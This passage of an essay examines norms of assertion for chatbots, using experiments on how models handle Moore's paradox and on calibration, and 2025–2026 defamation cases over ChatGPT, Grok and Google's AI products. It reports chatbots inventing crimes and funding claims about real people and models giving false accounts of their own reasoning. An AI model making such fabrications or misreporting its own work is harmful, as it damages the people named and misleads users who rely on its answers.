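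In the next test, a teacher asked Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin read "The side gate is closed" and added "but I don't believe that". This classroom setting raised the models' acceptance of Moore's sentence by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. It raised acceptance of the harmless sentence by only 6 and 15 points. Zheng and colleagues also had Robin say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on the worksheet. Acceptance of that sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models therefore responded to the difference between reading a claim aloud and making it.

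A competent listener could work this out by considering what a speaker in Robin's position would say. To test whether the models did so, the researchers used a theory in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. If u is a sentence and s is a situation, the probability that the speaker says u is

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u)/N(u),

where A(s, u) is 1 if the norm allows the sentence in that situation and 0 if it doesn't, and N(u) is the number of situations in which the sentence is true. Dividing by N(u) favours informative sentences, which are true in few situations. Suppose Robin is reading aloud, so that she may say either the bare proposition or Moore's sentence, and that the first is true in three of the situations under consideration and the second in two. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says the bare proposition 40 per cent of the time and Moore's sentence 60 per cent. The listener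 reasons backwards from the sentence to the situation:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s),

where P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand. If a speaker would never say u in some situation, the listener should rule that situation out, however likely it was.

Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations involving a speaker named Robin, which differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. To learn how each model expects a speaker to behave, they asked it how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. They then asked it separately how likely each situation was, given what she had said.

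The most revealing situation is one in which Robin's evidence and belief conflict. For example, she has seen good inspection results for a glass skywalk but still believes the glass will give way. A belief norm allows her to say "The skywalk isn't safe". Under a norm of good reasons, she should say that it is safe, and could even add that she doesn't believe it. Almost every model treated it as possible that Robin would say what she believed rather than what her evidence supported. Across all the situations, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models fitted the belief norm best, while the K2 models fitted both norms equally well when they reasoned first.

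But the models' answers as listeners did not match their answers as speakers. Many models that, as speakers, had ruled out Moore's sentence for Robin on the skywalk later named that situation, as listeners, as a likely explanation for the sentence. With reasoning, the listeners in each family accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations that their own speakers had ruled out, compared with 2 to 34 per cent without reasoning.

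The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 70 per cent of the reasoning produced without context, the models went straight from a rule, such as "sincere assertion implies belief", to the verdict that the sentence made no sense. They named Moore's paradox in nearly half of all the reasoning, but never worked out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. In the skywalk situation, Claude Haiku mentioned the rule every time and based its verdict on it about half the time, though Zheng and colleagues consider the sentence acceptable there. They conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

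The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Larger commercial models may also behave differently. A remembered rule still has some value. The models mostly set it aside when Robin was reading aloud, which requires some grasp of what the rule is for.

### Judging Robin and obeying a norm

In these results, the belief norm describes how the models predict Robin will speak. The researchers asked how likely she was to say something, and people often assert what they believe against the evidence. It is sensible for a model to predict that Robin, who is frightened, will call the skywalk unsafe. That prediction doesn't imply that she ought to say so, and the same model might cite the inspection when asked about the skywalk itself.

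A model that judged perfectly what Robin may say might still not follow the same norm itself. Liars know that other people's lies are wrong. Conversely, small children usually say what they believe long before they can explain why Moore's sentence is odd.

The norm may not apply to the model at all. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) compares assertion to chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force. Some philosophers think that speakers must understand the norms of assertion or commit to them, while others require only that listeners can sanction speakers who break them. Correct judgements about Robin are at most evidence of understanding, and there is a further dispute about whether models can assert anything. But we can check whether models' answers conform to a norm without settling these questions.

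### Whether models' own claims conform

A model follows the belief norm only if it believes the answers it gives, and it is hard to say that a model believes a date if it gives a different one the next time. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues on short factual questions, GPT-5 answered 93 per cent of the questions when asked normally, but only 56 per cent when it had to decline if its two attempts disagreed. So it did not reliably repeat about 40 per cent of the answers it normally gave.

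The same researchers tested something close to a norm of good reasons by telling models how confident they had to be before answering. Some philosophers think the standard for assertion varies in a similar way, depending on the stakes. On this view, "There is no cheese in this curry" needs better support when a guest has a deadly allergy than when they merely dislike cheese. The models in the experiment only partly followed the norm they were given, perhaps because most tests reward guessing.

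Every false answer breaks the knowledge norm. On the hard questions in AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1's answers broke it more than three times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon's. An unhedged answer to such a question is therefore a much better sign of truth from Gemini 4 Carbon than from Claude Fable 5.1, though a user might not notice any difference in wording.

Hedges could convey the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, words such as "probably" and "I think" reduce a speaker's commitment to a claim, while "surely" strengthens it. A hedged claim can also meet a strict norm that the unhedged claim would break. A model that doesn't know that a botanist was born on 9 May may well know that this is probably the date.

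A hedge is useful only if it matches the chance of being right. If answers with "probably" and flat answers are both right 80 per cent of the time, the user learns nothing from the word. Confidence stated as a number is easier to check. In the 2025 tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o's average confidence on science questions without supporting text was 19.5 percentage points higher than its accuracy. When the questions came with a correct explanation, the gap narrowed to about 7 points. These figures are only indirect evidence about the wording of today's models, because GPT-4o is now old and people don't usually ask a chatbot for a percentage.

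DeVilling imagines a model that is 70 per cent confident in each of its 50 answers, states them all without hedging, and gets 15 wrong. Which of these answers are proper depends on the norm. On the knowledge norm, the 15 wrong answers are improper, and the other 35 may be too. On Mandelkern and Dorst's view, all 50 could be acceptable in a quiz where everyone expects best guesses.

### What people expect of a chatbot

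Experiments on human speakers mostly support a norm that requires good reasons for an assertion, though this is disputed. In *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, participants read about Bob, who has good reason to believe that Jill drives an American car. In one version, she has since switched to a German car. In the United States, 80 per cent of participants thought Bob should still say that she drives an American car, as did 75 per cent in Germany and 83 per cent in Japan. In *The norm of assertion*, Kneer likewise found that justification predicted people's judgements better than knowledge or truth did. Participants also thought that a hunch was not enough.

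Earlier experiments by John Turri had suggested that the norm is knowledge. Most participants said that Maria, a watch collector whose inventory mistakenly listed a certain Rolex, should not tell a guest she owned it. Critics noted that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes wrong. They also argued that "should" is ambiguous, since it can mean what would serve Maria's aims or what the rules of assertion permit. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* defends the truth requirement and argues that a confounding factor explains the contrary results.

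It is less clear whether people apply the same norm to chatbots. HERA's *NIHAI*, a European research project on what people expect from conversations with AI, lists its experiments comparing norms of assertion for chatbots and humans as in preparation. One of its published studies found that in moral decisions where fairness conflicted with the greatest overall benefit, people favoured fairness more often for an AI than for a human. That study concerned decisions, so it doesn't show which standard people apply to statements.

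A chatbot that still names Samuel Wanjiru as the Olympic marathon record holder is in Bob's position, because its answer was right when its training text ended. People might excuse it as they excused Bob. But Bob had no particular reason to think Jill had changed her car, whereas a chatbot's developers know that some of its information is out of date, so people might expect it to check or say how old its information is.

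## Who asserts a chatbot's false statement about a real person

When a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime, the speaker could be the chatbot, the company that runs it, or nobody. Who counts as the speaker matters to the person accused, who may want someone to withdraw the statement or pay for the damage. In 2025, courts in Georgia and Hamburg ruled on two such statements.

### ChatGPT and the radio host

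In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made up the accusation, and he did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

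In May 2025 Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. The first was that the statement had no defamatory meaning. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the test under Georgia law is whether people could reasonably understand a statement as describing "actual facts" about the person. The extracts in Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) show that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings about errors, and was asking about a lawsuit more recent than ChatGPT's information. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking it.

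The second ground was that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters's lawyer had argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up falsehoods about people, the ABA Journal reports. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for any mistake, however hard it tried to prevent it. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not challenge this. The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction.

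The first ground depends heavily on what Riehl knew. Someone who had never caught ChatGPT making things up might have believed the summary, so the ruling does not show that ChatGPT's statements never count as statements of fact. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that a similar claim would also be hard to win in England and Wales, because claimants there must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

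### Grok and the campaign group

On 6 August 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, replied to a German user on the social network X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that, according to the post, got a large share of its money from the federal government. The post cited the news programme *Tagesschau* and reports from the German parliament as sources. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and asked the Hamburg Regional Court for an injunction.

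The court granted it on 23 September. The order, LG Hamburg (2025), forbids xAI to make or spread the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that it was credible. The company had a chance to respond but offered nothing in support, so the court treated the claim as false for the purposes of the case, without investigating Campact's finances itself.

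The court's reasoning about AI takes up only three short paragraphs. In the court's view, users give Grok's posts particular weight because Grok describes its own statements as based on facts. The court saw no reason to think that users discount the posts because a machine writes them. It held xAI responsible because xAI runs the account and had made the statements its own by presenting them there.

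The two courts were answering different questions, so their rulings may not conflict. Walters sought damages, which required him to prove fault. Campact sought an injunction to stop the statement, and German law allows one against whoever causes such a disturbance, even without fault. The Georgia court also considered one sceptical reader of a private conversation, while the Hamburg court considered the average reader of a public post.

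### Cases from 2026

A Munich court examined authorship in much more detail in May 2026. Two publishers had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name and the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview answered "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The court treated this as Google's own statement (LG München I, 2026). The overview had its own wording and structure, and it connected the publishers with other firms, which none of the linked pages did. The first source it cited did not mention the publishers at all.

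Google argued that users could follow the links and check. The court answered that people are normally liable for a statement even if others can disprove it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, which many people read without opening the paper. The court also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google were not liable for the claims either, the publishers would have little protection.

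Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a trend in the Munich and Hamburg decisions and the competition-law rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm. The law is not yet settled, because the Hamburg and Munich orders are both interim measures and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

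The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 chatbot statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. In July, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams did not decide whether a chatbot's output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted this for the sake of argument. Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had evidence about which warnings Riehl saw, and the Delaware court did not yet have such evidence.

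Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on what the chatbot told him. It allegedly said that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was accusing the AI of constant fabrication while believing it on this point. Adams let the allegations stand because at this stage they only have to be possible. The chatbot's statements are poor evidence, since models can invent details such as a precise number of users and have given false accounts even of their own calculations. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory of malice, which uses a chatbot's own statements as evidence against the company that made it.

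In another pending case, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, LTL LED is seeking over $100 million from Google because an AI tool falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. LTL LED alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result, which is the kind of harm that Walters lacked. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court.

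### Whether the chatbot asserts anything

A court can hold a company liable without deciding whether the chatbot itself asserted something. In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne set out the philosophical case that chatbots make assertions. Developers arguably design chatbots partly to be informative. Chatbots also seem to switch between stating, asking, joking and storytelling. Riehl asked for a summary of a real lawsuit, so it would have been odd to treat the reply as a short story. When someone challenges a claim, chatbots can often defend it, explain it or take it back, which a talking thermometer cannot do.

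Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and listeners must be able to sanction the speaker for breaking the rules of assertion. A base model probably fails the first requirement because its function is only to produce likely text. Butlin and Viebahn think some models meet it after training that rewards correct answers. The statements about Walters and Campact could therefore both have had a descriptive function, even though they were false.

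The second requirement has three parts. Listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn argue that chatbots don't meet the third. They imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to its loss of credibility, but the loss doesn't harm it. ChatGPT and Grok are in the same position, since it was OpenAI that stood to lose money in the lawsuit and it is xAI that stands to lose money from the fine.

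A tourist can lie to a stranger without risking anything, and on Butlin and Viebahn's account the lie is still an assertion, because a loss of credibility could be bad for the tourist even if it won't happen this time. It is harder for them to explain what gives a system interests of its own. They suggest that it would probably have to be conscious or care about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

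A moral argument leads to the same conclusion, that chatbots cannot assert. Cooperative speakers try to get things right for their listeners, which is a form of respect, and we owe respect to those who respect us. If we don't owe chatbots this respect, they are not cooperative speakers and so, on this argument, cannot assert. This last step is doubtful, because a con artist shows listeners no respect and still makes assertions. At most, the argument shows that ChatGPT was not Riehl's partner in a conversation.

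Williams and Bayne think it is unsatisfactory to say either that chatbots make assertions or that they don't, so they propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, based on how children come to assert things. A toddler who points at a cow and says "dog" is doing more than making a noise, but may not yet understand what it is to vouch for a claim. On this view, the statements about Walters and Campact were both proto-assertions. This explains why they resemble ordinary accusations so closely, but it doesn't identify anyone who must answer for them. When a toddler says something false and hurtful about a neighbour, we don't hold the toddler responsible, and we don't usually say that the parents said it either.

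The philosopher Neri Marsili holds that chatbot outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, similarly treats whether a model has said something as relative to a framework. The table applies four common conceptions to the two statements.

| What assertion requires | ChatGPT on Walters | Grok on Campact |
|---|---|---|
| Words that present a claim as true | Mostly, although OpenAI's expert found warnings and contradictions in the output | Yes, and the post named sources |
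| A speaker capable of belief | Disputed | Disputed |
| A speaker who undertakes to defend the claim | Doubtful, since OpenAI told users to check | Arguably xAI, since Grok claimed to rely on facts |
| A speaker who can suffer from being wrong | OpenAI, but not ChatGPT | xAI, but not Grok |

In the first and third rows, Grok's post comes closer to assertion than ChatGPT's summary does. The difference comes from how the companies presented their chatbots and from the text itself, not from anything known about the models' inner workings.

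### Owing reasons

The third row of the table reflects the inferentialist view developed by the philosopher Robert Brandom. On this view, when you assert something, you commit to giving reasons for it if asked, and you allow others to repeat it on your authority. Schlangen (2025) quotes a definition of such a commitment as a social status, which people have because others in their community treat them as committed.

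Grok's post looked like an attempt to give reasons, since it named *Tagesschau* and parliamentary reports. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* sets out the inferentialist argument that this is not enough. On this view, a model can reproduce the patterns in people's reasoning without grasping that one claim justifies another, and statistical regularities, however sophisticated, can never amount to that grasp. Training with human feedback corrects the model's outputs, but on this view it does not teach the model what it owes to others.

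If commitment is a social status, however, we should also look at whom people treat as committed. The Hamburg court asked xAI for reasons and, when xAI gave none, treated the claim as false. Brandom thinks people do something similar to one another in conversation. So on an inferentialist view, xAI is the best candidate for the speaker. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, which had told Riehl to check what ChatGPT produced. A critic could also reply that courts often impose duties that people never undertook, so the ruling may have given xAI a new commitment.

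### Make-believe and bullshit

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, denies that chatbots' outputs literally mean anything, because nobody produces them with the intention to communicate. Users make believe that the outputs have meaning, and they can learn about the real world this way. Similarly, someone who says a town is on the heel of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot, but gives real information about where the town is. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments and calls what users get from them quasi-testimony.

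This account fits Riehl fairly well, since he was cautious about ChatGPT's output and checked it. It fits the readers of Grok's post less well, because they probably didn't think they were pretending, and the Hamburg court assumed that they took the post as fact. Mallory could answer that people can take part in make-believe without noticing, as when they talk about the sun going down. But if make-believe can give people knowledge, it can also give them false beliefs about Campact, so the account doesn't solve the problem of responsibility.

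In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who care about the truth because they want to hide it, and bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because its designers built it to produce convincing text, not to convey truths. The summary of the lawsuit is an example of this, since it described in detail a complaint that ChatGPT had no information about.

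One reply to the charge of bullshitting is that post-training now rewards many models for correct answers. A model that declines to answer about an unfamiliar name, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did about the invented Michael Batkin, is not wholly indifferent to whether its answer is true. Another reply is that indifference to the truth is a fault only in something that could care, so the charge may fit companies better than models. "Reckless disregard" for the truth, one of the two forms of actual malice, is close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. Walters failed to show reckless disregard because OpenAI had made considerable efforts to reduce errors, whereas Starbuck alleges that Google knew about the problem and did nothing.

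### Standing behind a statement nobody saw

The most popular way to find a responsible speaker is to treat the chatbot as a proxy. As *Chatting with Bots* recounts, Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013 with the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter speaks, but the father makes the request and is responsible for it. In the same way, a company could make a proxy assertion through its chatbot. Nickel also allows that in some cases nobody is responsible.

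Williams and Bayne object that in ordinary cases it is clear who is speaking through the proxy. The father decided to ask for flour, but nobody at xAI decided to say anything about Campact. If the daughter told the shopkeeper that a neighbour was a thief, the father might have to apologise, but he would not have made the accusation. Riehl's case is even less clear, because his own request prompted the summary.

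Still, people can stand behind statements they have never seen. A press officer who answers a journalist's question speaks for the company, even if no director knows what the answer was, because the company authorised the officer in advance and told the public so. Similarly, under the German test in the Munich judgment, a company makes content its own if a reasonable average user would think it had visibly taken responsibility for it. A company can meet that test without having read the statement. But a press officer understands the question and can be blamed for a reckless answer, so the officer and the company are both possible speakers, whereas the company may be the only possible speaker of a chatbot's post.

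If xAI is the speaker, it would seem to break the knowledge norm constantly, even when Grok's posts are true, because people at xAI see hardly any of them. One could reply that an organisation can know things that none of its members know, as the UN Population Commission perhaps did before its report came out. But the commission endorsed that report, whereas xAI has adopted only the system that writes the posts. Whether adopting the system is enough for knowledge depends on how reliable the system is.

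*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that a responsibility gap remains even when we name a proxy's owner. Speakers take on commitments to the particular people they address. If a colleague had made the embezzlement claim to him, Riehl could have asked for evidence and felt let down when there was none. ChatGPT can produce more text in reply but has no obligation to him, and OpenAI was not part of the conversation. A court can order a company to pay or to stop, but the listener still has no one who vouched for the claim.

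A company becomes much more like an ordinary speaker who refuses to take something back if it leaves a statement up after learning that someone disputes it. The Munich court left open whether Google has to check a particular overview only after someone has pointed out a problem, because the publishers had complained twice. It held that Google could then have compared the overview with the linked pages. Grok's post was still online when the Hamburg court ruled. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements, but Adams did not know what the letters contained. Walters never asked for a retraction.

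This works best for a single post that stays the same. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a company that corrects one false statement about Starbuck may not prevent a different one the next day. The company would then have to vouch for its efforts to prevent such statements rather than for any particular sentence.

### Whether a disclaimer cancels an assertion

OpenAI's warnings helped it to win, but Walters argued that they should not have mattered. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison is apt because such a preface weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim without removing it, and still leaves the listener with a reason to suspect the person being discussed.

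A disclaimer can cancel an assertion if it changes what the speaker is doing. Someone who says "I'm only testing the microphone" and then "Walters stole the money" has accused nobody. A notice that a chatbot may make mistakes does not do this, because the company that posts it also invites people to use the chatbot to find things out. If the notice meant that the company presented none of the answers as true, a confident answer above the notice would come close to Moore's paradox, as if the company said "Walters stole the money, but we don't claim that he did".

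A general warning is also weak evidence about any particular claim. It appears whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can help a new user judge how far to trust the chatbot overall but not which statements to doubt. Riehl had better evidence because he knew the lawsuit was too recent for ChatGPT to have information about it, which is an undercutting defeater for the whole summary. Cason's ruling relied on both the warnings and this knowledge, so it does not establish that the warnings alone would have been enough. According to Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if they were enough.

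The German decisions leave room for a sufficiently clear warning, but perhaps not much. Grok's statements had been advertised as factual, and the Munich court found no sign in the overview that it might be unreliable. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google still insisted that "people can dig deeper and verify". The court had already pointed out that if everyone knew they had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. Tedone expects warnings in general to become a weaker defence as chatbots become more accurate and trusted, because it will be harder to argue that a reasonable person would not have believed them.
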